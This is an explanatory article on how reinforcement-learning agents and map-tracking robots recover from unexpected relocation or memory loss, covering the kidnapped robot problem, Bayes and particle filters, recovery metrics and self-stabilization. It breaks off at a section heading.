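# How reinforcement-learning agents recover from unexpected relocation or memory loss

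## What happens to an agent that is moved or loses its memory, and how is recovery measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Experiments usually run in episodes, each a single attempt at a task, from a starting position until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, a set of distance readings or a line of text, and chooses an action. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy.

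An agent can be disrupted during an episode in two ways. In a relocation, which older robotics work calls kidnapping, someone moves the agent to another place without telling it. Its memory is then stale, because what it stored about its surroundings was right before the move but is now wrong. In a memory reset, the agent stays where it is but loses everything it has stored about the task so far. A household robot is relocated when its owner picks it up and moves it, and its memory is reset when its software restarts halfway through a room. How much either disruption matters depends on how heavily the policy relied on memory beforehand.

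### A robot in a corridor

Take a corridor of 20 cells with three identical doors, at cells 4, 9 and 17. A robot starts at cell 1, moves one cell per step and has to stop at the third door.

Suppose first that the robot's sensor reports the number of the cell it stands in. The task is then a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a problem in which the agent observes everything relevant to its choice. *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) defines an MDP as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$ of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the rewards, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a function $\pi: S \to A$ from states to actions, and an optimal policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. For the robot, the states are the 20 cells, and an optimal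 policy is to go right from any cell below 17, go left from any cell above it, and stop at 17.

If the robot's sensor is replaced with a cheaper one that reports only "door" or "wall", the robot no longer observes its cell, though the cell still determines what it ought to do. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which adds to the tuple a set of observations and a function giving the probability of each observation in each state. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, write the policy for such a problem as $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_{0:t-1})$, the probability of an action given the current observation and the history of earlier observations, actions and rewards. The history matters in the corridor because cells 4, 9 and 17 now give the same reading, which is called perceptual aliasing, but a robot that has counted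 the doors on its way can still stop at the right one.

### Policies with and without memory

A reactive policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) writes this policy as $\pi_t(a_t \mid o_t)$, with no term for the past. AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that the optimal action in an MDP depends only on the current observation, so ignoring the past does not hurt performance there.

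A memory-based policy needs a second rule beside the one that picks actions, a rule for keeping the memory up to date:

$$m_{t+1} = \phi(m_t, o_{t+1}, a_t)$$

The function $\phi$ computes the new memory from the old memory, the new observation and the last action. (*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) adds the reward to the inputs when the observation does not already include it.) For the door-counting robot, $m$ is a single number, $\phi$ adds one to it at every "door", and the policy is to drive right until the number reaches three. The memory need not be a belief (a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in). Updating a belief exactly requires a model of how the world behaves, but $\phi$ does not need one, and a neural network can learn it from experience.

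Learned agents store the past in several forms. The simplest is a window of the last few observations, also called frame stacking (*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, 2025). A recurrent network compresses the history so far into a hidden state, a vector carried from one time step to the next. A transformer keeps a record of past steps and uses attention to retrieve information from those within its context. Cherepanov and colleagues define an agent's context length $K$ as the number of steps it can process at once, which is 1 for a simple feedforward network and up to the attention span for a transformer.

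Other agents keep memories that a person could inspect. The navigation system in *SuperNav-1.5* (2026) uses captions, an occupancy map (which shows free and blocked space), and "memory nodes" that the agent can look up and update. The agents in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) keep a written summary that they rewrite from time to time.

How an experimenter empties a memory depends on which of these kinds it is. They can fill a window with blanks, reset a hidden state to its initial vector, cut the earlier steps out of an attention context, delete a map, or overwrite a summary with the one the agent began with. Some memories also have parts that can be removed separately. One test condition in *SuperNav-1.5* lets the agent keep its map from an earlier session but gives it no starting position on that map and disables the mechanism for finding one. The agent keeps everything it knew about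 the building but cannot tell where in the building it is.

A reset also does not turn a memory-based policy into a reactive one. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) makes this point about robot arms that keep a bank of past observations. After the experimenters clear the bank, it refills with whatever the robot observes next. Similarly, if the corridor robot's count is set to zero, it starts counting again at the next door and treats the new count as reliable even though it is not.

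### The kidnapped robot

Roboticists called unexpected relocation the "kidnapped robot problem" long before anyone trained neural networks to navigate. Reference works usually trace the problem to Engelson and McDermott's *Error correction in mobile robot map learning* (1992), which covers more than kidnapping. Most work on map-learning robots at the time tried to keep errors out of the map. Engelson and McDermott argued that this must reach a point of diminishing returns, and that a robot should also be able to detect and correct the errors that get in anyway.

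By the end of the 1990s, the term "kidnapped robot" had a settled meaning and a related term, "wake-up robot". *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011; first appeared in 1999) distinguishes the two. Somebody carries a kidnapped robot to an arbitrary location while it is operating, whereas a wake-up robot has to find its position with no prior knowledge. A footnote describes the wake-up problem as the special case of kidnapping in which the robot is told that somebody has carried it away.

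*Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Thrun, Fox and colleagues, 2000) ranks kidnapping, in which a robot is moved without being told, as harder than finding a position from scratch, because the kidnapped robot may firmly believe that it is somewhere else. A robot that knows it has just woken up starts with probability spread over the whole building, and each sensor reading narrows it down. A kidnapped robot has put nearly all its probability on one wrong spot and must first undo that. A recent textbook, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), makes the same distinctions and describes the kidnapped robot's task as recovering from a grossly incorrect belief.

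This claim about stale memory comes from robotics, where the robot's belief about its location is explicit. It also applies to learned agents, but nobody can read a network's estimate of its location directly from its hidden state, so the harm can only be seen in the agent's behaviour.

### Four disturbances

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) shows that a policy with memory is equivalent to a reactive policy in a larger problem, whose state combines the agent's memory with the state of the world. Relocation and memory loss are then both sudden jumps in this combined state, but relocation changes the state of the world, while memory loss changes the agent's memory.

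Suppose the corridor robot has reached cell 12 and counted two doors, so the pair is (count 2, cell 12). If nothing disturbs it, it will stop correctly at cell 17.

| Disturbance | Pair afterwards | What the door-counting robot does next |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation, memory intact | count 2, cell 2 | Counts the door at cell 4 as the third and stops there: wrong door |
| Memory reset in place | count 0, cell 12 | Counts the door at cell 17 as the first and drives past it |
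| Another episode's memory, same place | count 1, cell 12 | Counts the door at cell 17 as the second and drives past it |
| Relocation and reset together | count 0, cell 2 | Counts all three doors and stops at cell 17, if time allows |

The robot recovers only in the last row, even though being moved and losing its memory together seems like the harshest treatment. Losing the memory corrects the error caused by the move, because a count of zero happens to be right at cell 2. In robotics, this row is close to the wake-up problem, and the first row is the kidnapped robot problem.

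An agent that is moved and loses its memory at the same time is in the same position as one starting fresh at the new location, except that it has already used some of its steps and may have changed the world. If the robot has 25 steps for the whole task and uses 11 to reach cell 12, it has 14 left. If it is then moved to cell 2, it needs 15 steps to reach cell 17 and fails by one, whereas a fresh start from cell 2 with all 25 steps would have succeeded. A fair comparison therefore gives the fresh start only the steps that remained at the moment of the move. It also keeps the world as the agent had left it, with the same doors open and the same objects gone.

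*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* reports summary transplants, which replace every task's summary with another task's at one boundary in a run and leave the network weights and the buffer of recent experience unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prepare two different histories that end in exactly the same present, including the camera image, the joint positions and the controller's internal clock, and then query the policy for an action under each. In their main example, a robot has picked up a block from one of two trays and must return it to the same tray. Both trays are now empty, so the image alone doesn't show which one is correct.

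### Measuring recovery

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of episodes that reach the goal. A robot that wanders about for ten minutes before arriving counts the same as one that drives straight there. Navigation research therefore often reports SPL as well, which stands for success weighted by path length:

$$\mathrm{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

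Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeded and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and $p_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. A successful episode scores 1 if the agent took the shortest path and one half if its path was twice as long.

SPL can penalise an agent for being relocated. If the shortest route is 10 metres and somebody puts a robot back at the start after it has covered 6 of them, it may then drive the full 10 metres without a wrong turn. It has travelled 16 metres, so the episode scores 10/16, or about 0.63, instead of 1. Measuring both the shortest route and the distance travelled from the new position onwards avoids this penalty.

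Neither number measures how quickly an agent recovers. Recovery time is the number of steps after a disturbance until performance returns to a stated share of its undisturbed level, such as 90 per cent. For agents that track their position, researchers more often measure recovery time in seconds and use the error of the position estimate instead of task performance. The result also depends on choices the definition leaves open, such as when timing starts. In *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a simulated drone undergoes a kidnapping that lasts from second 2 to second 12, and timing starts at second 2. A standard position tracker takes 16.9 seconds to recover and an improved one takes 2.9. If timing started at second 12, the standard tracker would take 6.9 seconds, and the improved one would already have recovered.

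Runs that never recover are a worse problem, because they have no recovery time to average. *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026) reports the share of recoveries beside the time, and its figures show why one should. The experimenters set a robot down at ten places in each of two environments. A standard localization package, nav2-amcl, settled on a position in 7 of the 10 cases in the first environment, taking 59.04 seconds on average, and in 2 of the 10 in the second, taking 56.8 seconds. Going by the times alone, the second environment was slightly easier. It was much harder, and the failures dropped out of the average. (The new method settled in all twenty cases, in under a second in the first environment and in 12.3 seconds on average in the second.)

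In that comparison, the experimenters triggered nav2-amcl's search of the whole map as soon as the robot touched the floor, but gave their own method no signal. Under Fox and colleagues' definition, nav2-amcl was therefore solving the easier wake-up problem, yet it still performed worse.

### Why a raw drop in success misleads

Relocation experiments can report the success rate without the move minus the success rate after it, but this difference may partly reflect whether the new location is better or worse than the old one. *StratXplore* (2024) made this comparison for agents that follow written directions through a building, using four kidnapping scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the second scenario, the experimenters moved the agent to a point on the correct route. The StratXplore agent's success rate rose by 3 points in one of the two reported figures and 2 in the other, probably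 because the new location was better than the old one.

Places can just as easily be worse: further from the goal, or in a part of the building where every corridor looks alike. The corridor has such a place. A robot switched on at cell 12 with a count of zero will drive past the third door, and no stale memory is to blame, because it has no memory yet. The fresh start separates the two causes. An illustration with invented numbers:

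- undisturbed, the agent succeeds in 80% of episodes;
- from a fresh start at the new place, it succeeds in 70%;
- after relocation to that place with its memory intact, it succeeds in 45%.

The raw drop is 35 points (80 minus 45). Of these, 10 come from the new location (80 minus 70), since an agent with nothing wrong in its memory loses them too. The other 25 (70 minus 45) come from the stale memory. The 25-point figure is more useful for improving the agent, because clearing the memory at the moment of the move would recover those points, provided that the agent could detect the move and that the fresh start used for comparison had the same time left.

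Two agents can show the same drop in performance after being moved, but for different reasons. Suppose both fall from 80% to 60%. If the first also scores 60% when it starts in the new place without its earlier memory, that memory did no net harm and the place accounts for the whole drop. If the second scores 80% under the same conditions, its drop is due entirely to memory.

The 25 points are a net figure, equal to the harm from outdated memory minus the benefit of memory that is still correct. A relocation seldom makes everything in memory wrong. Suppose the corridor task had a screen at cell 1 showing which door to stop at. A robot that got the door number there and was then moved to cell 2 would have the wrong count but would still have the right door number, which a robot starting fresh at cell 2 would lack. For an agent that has explored for a long time, the benefit could well exceed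 the harm. The second part of the split would then be negative, and the relocated agent would do better than the fresh one.

Estimating the split also takes more data than estimating a single success rate, because each part is a difference between success rates. With 100 independent episodes per condition, the 10 points attributed to the place in the example would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so we couldn't be sure that the place mattered. With 1,000 episodes per condition, the margin would be about 4 points.

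Running the same episodes with and without a disturbance helps isolate its effect. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) does this with a robot that defends a goal in air hockey and sometimes loses track of the puck. The experimenters clear the robot's recurrent state when tracking fails and compare the result with the same shots played without the reset. In the condition where tracking never fails, no reset occurs, and the records of all 225 episodes match byte for byte, which rules out any other difference between the two runs.

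When an agent's memory is reset in place, the drop in performance from the undisturbed run measures only the value of the lost information, because the agent has not moved. An agent given another episode's memory both lacks its own information and acts on the wrong information, so separating these effects requires an intermediate comparison. The transplant experiment in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* therefore includes a control group whose summaries were cleared once, at the same boundary as the transplant. Any shortfall of the transplant group against this control group measures the harm from having wrong information rather than none.

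### The claim

A common claim is that reactive policies recover from relocation or memory loss, while memory-based policies degrade. The reasoning is that a reactive policy has no stored information that could be wrong, so after a move it responds to what is in front of it. A memory-based policy, on this view, keeps acting on information that no longer fits or lacks information it was built to rely on.

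*Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* gives direct evidence on memory loss in the air-hockey experiment. When the robot lost track of the puck for 400 milliseconds, it saved 96.0% of shots with its memory intact and 50.2% when the experimenters emptied its recurrent state at the start of the gap. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025) gives less direct evidence on wrong information that stays in memory. Adding noise to a single past observation in recorded runs caused a disturbance that could persist in a recurrent network's state and alter its choices far into the future. This experiment did not relocate the agent.

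The word "recover" in the claim can mean either losing little success after a move or succeeding often after it. A reactive policy has no memory to go stale, so by definition it succeeds as often after relocation as from a fresh start with equal time left. The memory part of its loss is therefore always zero, but its success rate from a fresh start may still be low. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a move lowers a reactive policy's success rate from 50% to 40% and that of the memory-based policy in the earlier example from 80% to 45%. The reactive policy loses 10 percentage points and the memory-based policy loses 35, but the memory-based policy still succeeds more often after the move.

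The claim needs two tests. The test for reactive policies is whether the agent can finish the task from a fresh start at the new place, using whatever it can observe there. The test for memory-based policies measures whether success after a relocation is lower than success from a fresh start at the new place, how much lower success is after a memory reset than in an undisturbed run, and whether either gap closes before the episode ends.

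## How do robots that track their own position recover from being moved?

A robot that tracks its position on a map stores its memory as an explicit belief about where it is. Researchers can therefore calculate how long a wrong belief will last after the robot is moved, and which software changes would shorten that time.

### The Bayes filter

The standard rule for updating a belief is the Bayes filter, which does the job of the function $\phi$ in the previous section. It alternates two steps. In the predict step, the filter shifts the belief by the distance the robot has just driven and blurs it slightly, because wheels slip. In the correct step, it multiplies the probability of each place by the likelihood of the latest sensor reading at that place, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Thrun and colleagues write both steps as one equation:

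$$\mathrm{Bel}(x_t) = \eta\, p(o_t \mid x_t) \int p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, \mathrm{Bel}(x_{t-1})\, dx_{t-1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's pose (its position and heading), $a_{t-1}$ is the movement measured by its wheel sensors, $o_t$ is the latest reading, and $\eta$ is the rescaling factor. The integral is the predict step, and it contains the motion model, $p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. The sensor model is $p(o_t \mid x_t)$.

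Suppose a robot with a sensor that never errs starts at an unknown cell in the 20-cell corridor, which has doors at cells 4, 9 and 17. It first gives each cell a probability of 1/20. When it detects a door, it raises the probability of each door cell to 1/3 and rules out the rest. It then drives five cells to the right and detects a door again. If it had started at cell 9, it would now be at cell 14, which has no door, and if it had started at cell 17, it would have run out of corridor. It must therefore have started at cell 4, so all the probability moves to cell 9. Real sensors do err, so when Fox and colleagues explain the filter with a similar row of doors, they leave some probability on the places without a door after a single "door" reading.

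The same corridor shows an advantage of a belief over a simple count. After the door-counting robot was moved from cell 12 to cell 2, nothing in its memory conflicted with the door at cell 4. A robot with a belief and a map would have expected to be at cell 14 by then, where there is only wall. The "door" reading would conflict with that belief, giving the robot a chance to detect the error. How quickly it corrects itself depends on how much probability its filter still assigns to its true position.

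### Why a confident belief is slow to change

Suppose there are only two places, the old one and the new one, and that somebody has just moved the robot to the new one. Each reading is nine times as likely at the new place as at the old one, so each correct step multiplies the odds in favour of the new place by nine. After $n$ readings,

$$\frac{P_n(\text{new})}{P_n(\text{old})} = 9^n \times \frac{P_0(\text{new})}{P_0(\text{old})}$$

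| Probability of the new place just after the move | Readings until the filter prefers it |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 7 |
| One in $10^{12}$ | 13 |
| Zero | Never |
| Zero, but the motion model allows a jump there with probability 0.001 per step | 4 |

With a starting probability of one in a million, the filter needs seven readings, because $9^6$ is only 531,441, while $9^7$ is about 4.8 million. A starting probability of one in a trillion only roughly doubles the number of readings needed. But a probability of zero stays zero whatever the filter multiplies it by.

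Probabilities this small are a normal result of accurate tracking. If the filter starts with even odds and each reading at the old place favours that place by 9 to 1, the odds against the new place pass $10^{12}$ after 13 readings. Without jumps in the motion model, undoing $k$ such readings takes another $k$, plus one more to make the new place the likelier one, so an hour of correct tracking would take an hour to undo. Computer arithmetic makes this worse, because double-precision numbers cannot go below about $10^{-324}$. After some 340 readings, the probability of the new place would become exactly zero.

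Allowing for jumps solves this problem. At each predict step, the filter moves a thousandth of the old place's probability, however high it is, to the new place. The new place's probability then rises to about 1% after one reading, 8% after two, 45% after three and 88% after four.

But this also makes the filter easier to mislead when nobody has moved the robot. Four wrong readings in a row now make it rate the wrong place as more likely. Suppose the sensor has two possible readings and gives the wrong one a tenth of the time, which matches the 9-to-1 ratio. A robot that takes ten independent readings a second would get four wrong ones in a row about every 18 minutes. A jump probability of one in a million would make such errors much rarer, because each would take seven wrong readings in a row, but the filter would also need seven readings to recover from a real relocation.

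### Monte Carlo localization

On a real map, a filter must store probabilities for far more than two places. Many position trackers use a Kalman filter, which stores the belief about the robot's position as a single bell curve. A bell curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent the belief that the robot is at one of three doors. According to Fox and colleagues, these trackers follow a robot accurately but usually need to know where it started, and they cannot find it again once they have lost it.

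Fox and colleagues instead divided the map into a grid, with cells 10 to 40 centimetres wide and headings 2 or 5 degrees apart. A grid can represent any number of peaks, but a floor of 600 square metres would need about 270,000 probabilities at the coarsest of those settings and nearly 11 million at the finest.

Dellaert, Fox and colleagues (1999), in *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, replaced the grid with a set of random samples, or particles, each of which is one guess at the robot's pose. Places with many particles are likely and places with few are unlikely. The method repeats three steps:

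1. Move every particle by the distance the robot has just driven, plus a random error.
2. Give each particle a weight equal to the likelihood of the latest sensor reading at its pose.
3. Draw a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses are copied and bad ones disappear.

In experiments, the method was faster and more accurate than the earlier grid methods, needed less memory, and could locate a robot whose starting position was unknown.

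The third step causes trouble after a relocation. A filter with 1,000 particles will nearly always have none at a place whose probability is one in a million. This in effect rounds the probability down to zero, the case in the table from which the filter never recovers. Drawing new particles does not help either, because the weights are only relative. After the move every particle fits the readings badly, but the filter still copies whichever ones fit least badly, so the particles can stay tightly clustered around a wrong position.

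Thrun and colleagues also point out that the basic method gets worse when the sensors are too accurate. With a very precise sensor, a particle must be almost exactly at the true pose to receive any weight, and a limited set of particles may not contain one that close. One remedy is to model the sensor as noisier than it really is. This lets nearby particles keep some weight, but each reading then provides less evidence.

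### Putting particles back

The simplest repair is to scatter a few particles at random over the map at every step, which is the particle version of allowing for jumps. But only about 1 random particle in 4,600 would land within half a metre and 30 degrees of the true pose on the 600-square-metre floor. A filter that scattered one per step would need thousands of steps to get one that close, and halving both tolerances would multiply that number by eight.

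Using the sensor reading to choose where to put the new particles is more efficient. Lenser and Veloso (2000), in *Sensor Resetting Localization for Poorly Modelled Mobile Robots*, add particles this way when the robot is lost. For example, if a robot sees a goalpost two metres away, the new particles can go on a circle with a two-metre radius around the goalpost. Lenser and Veloso used the method on legged robots in the RoboCup'99 football competition and report that it copes with movements missing from the motion model.

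However, a single sensor reading may not narrow down the robot's position much. Coltin and Veloso (2013), in *Multi-observation sensor resetting localization with ambiguous landmarks*, found that when a robot sees only a few similar-looking landmarks, sensor resetting spreads new particles over a wide area, including places that earlier observations had ruled out. They combined observations from several camera frames before placing particles. In experiments on NAO humanoid robots, the particles then converged on the true pose more efficiently.

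The filter also needs to know when to add particles. A common rule, known as augmented Monte Carlo localization, compares two running averages of how well the particles explain the readings. Let $w_t$ be the average particle weight at step $t$ before rescaling. The filter updates a slow average and a fast one:

$$w_{\text{slow}} \leftarrow w_{\text{slow}} + \alpha_{\text{slow}}(w_t - w_{\text{slow}}), \qquad w_{\text{fast}} \leftarrow w_{\text{fast}} + \alpha_{\text{fast}}(w_t - w_{\text{fast}})$$

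The rate $\alpha_{\text{fast}}$ is much larger than $\alpha_{\text{slow}}$, so the fast average follows recent readings while the slow one records what is normal for this robot in this building. When drawing new particles, the filter replaces each one with a random pose with probability

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right)$$

Suppose the average weight has long been 0.6 and drops to 0.06 when somebody moves the robot. With rates of 0.1 and 0.001, the filter replaces about 9% of the particles with random ones after the first bad reading and 58% after the tenth. If a person walking past the sensor caused the drop, the weights soon return to normal and the filter stops adding random particles. Because the filter compares weights with an average, nobody has to decide in advance what counts as a good weight, which differs between a bare corridor and a crowded hall.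 But if the new place looks just like the one where the robot expected to be, the weights do not fall and the filter adds no random particles.

Thrun and colleagues had a more basic objection to the earlier repairs, both random scattering and placing particles according to the latest reading. The added particles distort the belief, so the set no longer approximates the distribution that the Bayes filter defines. Their alternative, Mixture-MCL, generates some particles as most Monte Carlo localization does, by guessing a pose from the robot's movement and then weighting it by the sensor reading. It generates the others by guessing a pose from the sensor reading, then weighting it by how well it agrees with the previous belief and the measured movement. The sensor-based guesses provide candidates at the robot's true position, and weighting them against the previous belief makes it harder for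 one odd reading to overturn a good estimate.

This requires a quick way to find the poses that could have produced a given sensor reading. Thrun and colleagues learn the mapping from readings to poses from data beforehand and store it in a tree that the robot can search while it drives. They tested the method in simulation and on recordings from a tour-guide robot that worked in a crowded Smithsonian museum for two weeks in 1998. They report that it recovers from relocation faster than any earlier version of Monte Carlo localization and works with as few as 50 particles.

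All of these repairs are limited to the information the sensors supply. *Monte Carlo Localization in Highly Symmetric Environments* (2006) notes that most earlier approaches, including sensor resetting and Mixture-MCL, either failed in buildings with many identical-looking parts or needed a large number of particles.

### Noticing, relocalizing and replanning

Agha-mohammadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *SLAP*, divide recovery into three problems: detecting that someone has moved the robot, working out where it is now (relocalizing), and steering it to its goal from there. Their system, SLAP (simultaneous localization and planning), deals with all three.

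The test robot, a small wheeled machine carrying a laptop, drove around offices at Texas A&M University. Its webcam measured the distance and direction to printed markers on the walls, each with a unique pattern. The robot had the markers' locations stored, so it could predict both measurements from its belief about its own position. The system takes the largest distance error and the largest direction error among the visible markers and smooths each over time, so that one bad camera frame has little effect. If either smoothed error exceeds its limit, 1 metre for distance or 50 degrees for direction, the system treats the robot as lost.

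The system stores its estimate of the robot's position as a single bell curve, and when the robot is lost, the system widens the curve enough to cover the map almost evenly. In the two-place example, this would reset the odds to about even, so a single reading would favour the true place. Widening the curve also turns the kidnapped robot problem into the easier wake-up problem.

Replanning from the new position has to be quick, so the planner builds a graph covering the building before the robot sets out. Each node is a belief, meaning a position and a degree of certainty about it. After a relocation, the planner only has to connect the robot's new belief to nearby nodes and can reuse the rest of the graph. It also adds a node at the robot's estimated position but with less uncertainty. The robot first reaches this node, in practice by turning on the spot or moving very slowly until it has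 seen enough markers. Setting off at once would be dangerous, because a route that is safe from the estimated position may lead into a wall from the real one.

The best route after a relocation also depends on how well the robot can track its position on it. In a separate test without relocation, a conventional planner sent the robot through the nearer of two doors, where there were few markers, and only 27 of 100 runs avoided a collision. Agha-mohammadi and colleagues' planner chose the longer route, which passed more markers, and had a success probability of 88%.

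The relocation tests were demonstrations. In one run, the experimenters moved the robot twice. In a longer run, they moved it three times while doors closed and people walked about, and it still reached all three of its goals. Since every marker was unique, the robot needed to see very little to determine its position.

### Telling identical places apart

Widening a bell curve does not work when several places look the same. Agarwal, Tamjidi and Chakravorty (2015), in *Motion Planning in Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces (M3P)*, give the example of a robot in one of four identical rooms. The average of the four possible positions may lie inside a wall, and a movement that is safe in one room could cause a crash in another.

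Their planner, M3P, keeps a separate bell curve for each possible position. When the robot notices that it is lost, the planner spreads possible positions evenly over the map, weighs them by the sensor readings, and discards any whose share of the total weight falls below 1%. It then chooses a movement that will help tell the remaining ones apart:

1. For each possible position, it picks a nearby target where the robot would see something that it would not see near the other possible positions.
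2. It plans a path to each target.
3. It simulates every path from every possible position and counts how many positions the resulting observations would rule out, with a heavy penalty for collisions.
4. The robot follows the best path until a position has been ruled out or a collision looks possible, and then the planner starts again.

In simulation, Agarwal and colleagues moved a robot to one of six identical corridors in a warehouse. When the robot left its corridor, it saw no corner to its left, so the planner ruled out the two corridors where it would have seen one. Moving forward eliminated two more. The last two remained possible until the robot reached a landmark that existed in only one place. It then continued to its original goal.

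Most of the computing came at the beginning. On a laptop of the time, generating the possible positions took 51 seconds and the first plan took 59. The second plan took 12 seconds and the third about 4, because planning time grows with the square of the number of positions still possible.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the planner will narrow the possible positions down to one in finite time. If the robot completes the path planned for a position, its observations along the way confirm that it started there. Otherwise, the planner removes that position from its finite list and tries again. The proof assumes that the map does not change, that the true position is on the initial list, and that every possible position has a path that would confirm it. No such path exists in a perfectly symmetric building with no unique landmark.

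### Recent tests

Moving around to gather information takes time and can be risky for a lost robot. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a method for estimating the robot's position while it stands still, from a single sweep of a laser scanner. The method lists positions that the robot could physically reach, about one per square metre, and predicts from the map what the scanner would measure at each. It ranks these positions using a quick comparison of average distances, then uses a slower comparison to test 32 headings at each position. Finally, it adjusts the best candidates to fit the map more exactly, stopping early if one fits well enough.

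The test used eight positions in each of two buildings, one with offices, laboratories and halls and the other mostly long corridors. Each method ran on a low-powered onboard computer and had 20 attempts per position, with 30 seconds per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the estimate was within half a metre of the robot's true position and 30 degrees of its true heading. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight positions, and the shortest and longest average times reported for any one position.

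| Method | Mixed building | Corridor building | Average times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle filter with 8,000 particles (GMCL) | 16% | 6% | 17–29 s |
| Earlier single-scan method (CBGL) | 45% | 31% | 2–3 s |
| Global search in the mapping package Cartographer | 56% | 60% | 10–29 s |
| New method | 83% | 86% | 0.3–1.6 s |

The particle filter did poorly partly because the robot stood still during the test, and particle filters rely on movement to separate good guesses from bad ones. The averages also obscure two positions, one in each building, where the new method succeeded in only 10% and 5% of attempts and the other three methods never succeeded. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to places that a single scan cannot tell apart, where the robot would have to move to learn more.

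They also tested the methods when the building no longer matched the map. They made a map with a door closed, then tested the robot near that door with it closed and with it open. The new method succeeded every time in both conditions. Opening the door reduced Cartographer's success rate from 100% to 95%, the earlier single-scan method's from 75% to 50%, and the particle filter's from 35% to 10%.

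This experiment measures relocalization alone, because the experimenters started each search themselves. A robot working alone would first have to notice the move, so its overall chance of recovery would be lower. For example, if it noticed 80% of relocations and then found its position in 85% of those cases, it would recover from at most 68% of all relocations, because replanning could also fail.

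*Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026), whose recovery times appeared in the previous section, describes a method that searches the whole map afresh at every update, so it does not need to detect that the robot has been moved. It takes 16 distance readings and repeatedly divides the space of possible poses into smaller boxes, discarding every box where too few readings could match the map. Only 70 or 80% of the readings have to match, depending on the distance to the nearest wall, because people and furniture block some of them. The method then compares the remaining poses with the robot's recent movement to decide which is most likely.

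In the two-place example, the old place lost probability by a factor of nine with each reading. This method instead drops the old place as soon as too few readings match it, however long the robot has been sure of it. The new place is always on the list unless the method has overestimated how many readings should match. Memory still helps the robot choose between the remaining poses, but it cannot keep the true one off the list.

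The recovery times given earlier came from a 20-square-metre laboratory and a 70-square-metre apartment. The experimenters ran the same test on a 600-square-metre office floor. Both the new method and nav2-amcl, which uses Monte Carlo localization, started with the correct position. Each time, the experimenters put the robot down near people and, where possible, moved some of the furniture. The robot then drove slowly forward until each method had settled on a position.

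On the office floor, nav2-amcl did not settle on a single position in any of the ten cases. Across the office, laboratory and apartment, it settled in 9 of 30 cases. The new method settled in all 30, taking an average of 15.7 seconds on the office floor. These totals count how often each method settled on a single position, which may not have been the correct one.

The new method took much longer in the two larger environments than in the laboratory. Sixteen distances can fit several places on a large map equally well, and the robot then has to move until only one still fits.

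## Does a policy without memory recover?

A reactive policy stores nothing, so a memory reset cannot affect it, and after a relocation it acts just as it would have if it had reached the new place by itself. This is true by definition, but many policies that researchers call reactive don't quite fit the definition. Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, trained a wheeled robot to drive to a goal using a laser scanner. Their "feedforward" policy, a network without recurrent memory, receives the last three observations, taken a tenth of a second apart. After a move, the old observations drop out almost at once, so they hardly matter. The direction and distance to the goal, which are also inputs, matter more, because the physical robot needs its position on a map to work them out. It tracks that position with Monte Carlo localization, which gives the robot a longer memory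 outside the network. If somebody moved the robot, the tracker would keep supplying a direction calculated from the old position until it recovered.

The definition also leaves the main question open, which is whether the policy can reach the goal from where it now stands.

### Self-stabilization

Computer scientists call a system that always recovers "self-stabilizing". In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), Edsger Dijkstra considered a ring of machines in which each sees only its own state and its neighbours', and exactly one at a time should have the right to act. He called such a system self-stabilizing if it is certain to reach a legitimate state after a finite number of moves, whatever state it starts in. This definition is useful because nobody has to list the possible faults, since any temporary fault leaves the system in some state and the guarantee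 covers every state.

An agent's state here includes both its memory and the state of the world. The door-counting robot can hold a count of 0, 1 or 2 in any of 20 cells, so it has 60 possible states, and a self-stabilizing version would have to reach the third door from all of them. A reactive robot whose sensor reports its cell number has no memory, so it has only 20 states. It is self-stabilizing because it goes right below cell 17 and left above it, which takes it to the third door from any cell in at most 16 steps.

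But having fewer states to recover from does not guarantee recovery. Theorists of distributed computing also study "oblivious" robots, which repeatedly look at where the others are, compute a destination, move there and forget everything, so wrong memories cannot mislead them. Suppose two identical oblivious robots have to meet. If each goes to where the other is and they move at the same time, they swap places forever. If each goes to the midpoint instead, they meet at once when they move together, but when they take turns, each move only halves the gap, so they never meet. Neither robot can tell from the other's position whether they are moving together or taking turns.

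A reactive agent can get stuck for the same reason, because its observations don't contain enough information. It can also get stuck where they do, if it never learned in training how to act there.

### Places that look alike

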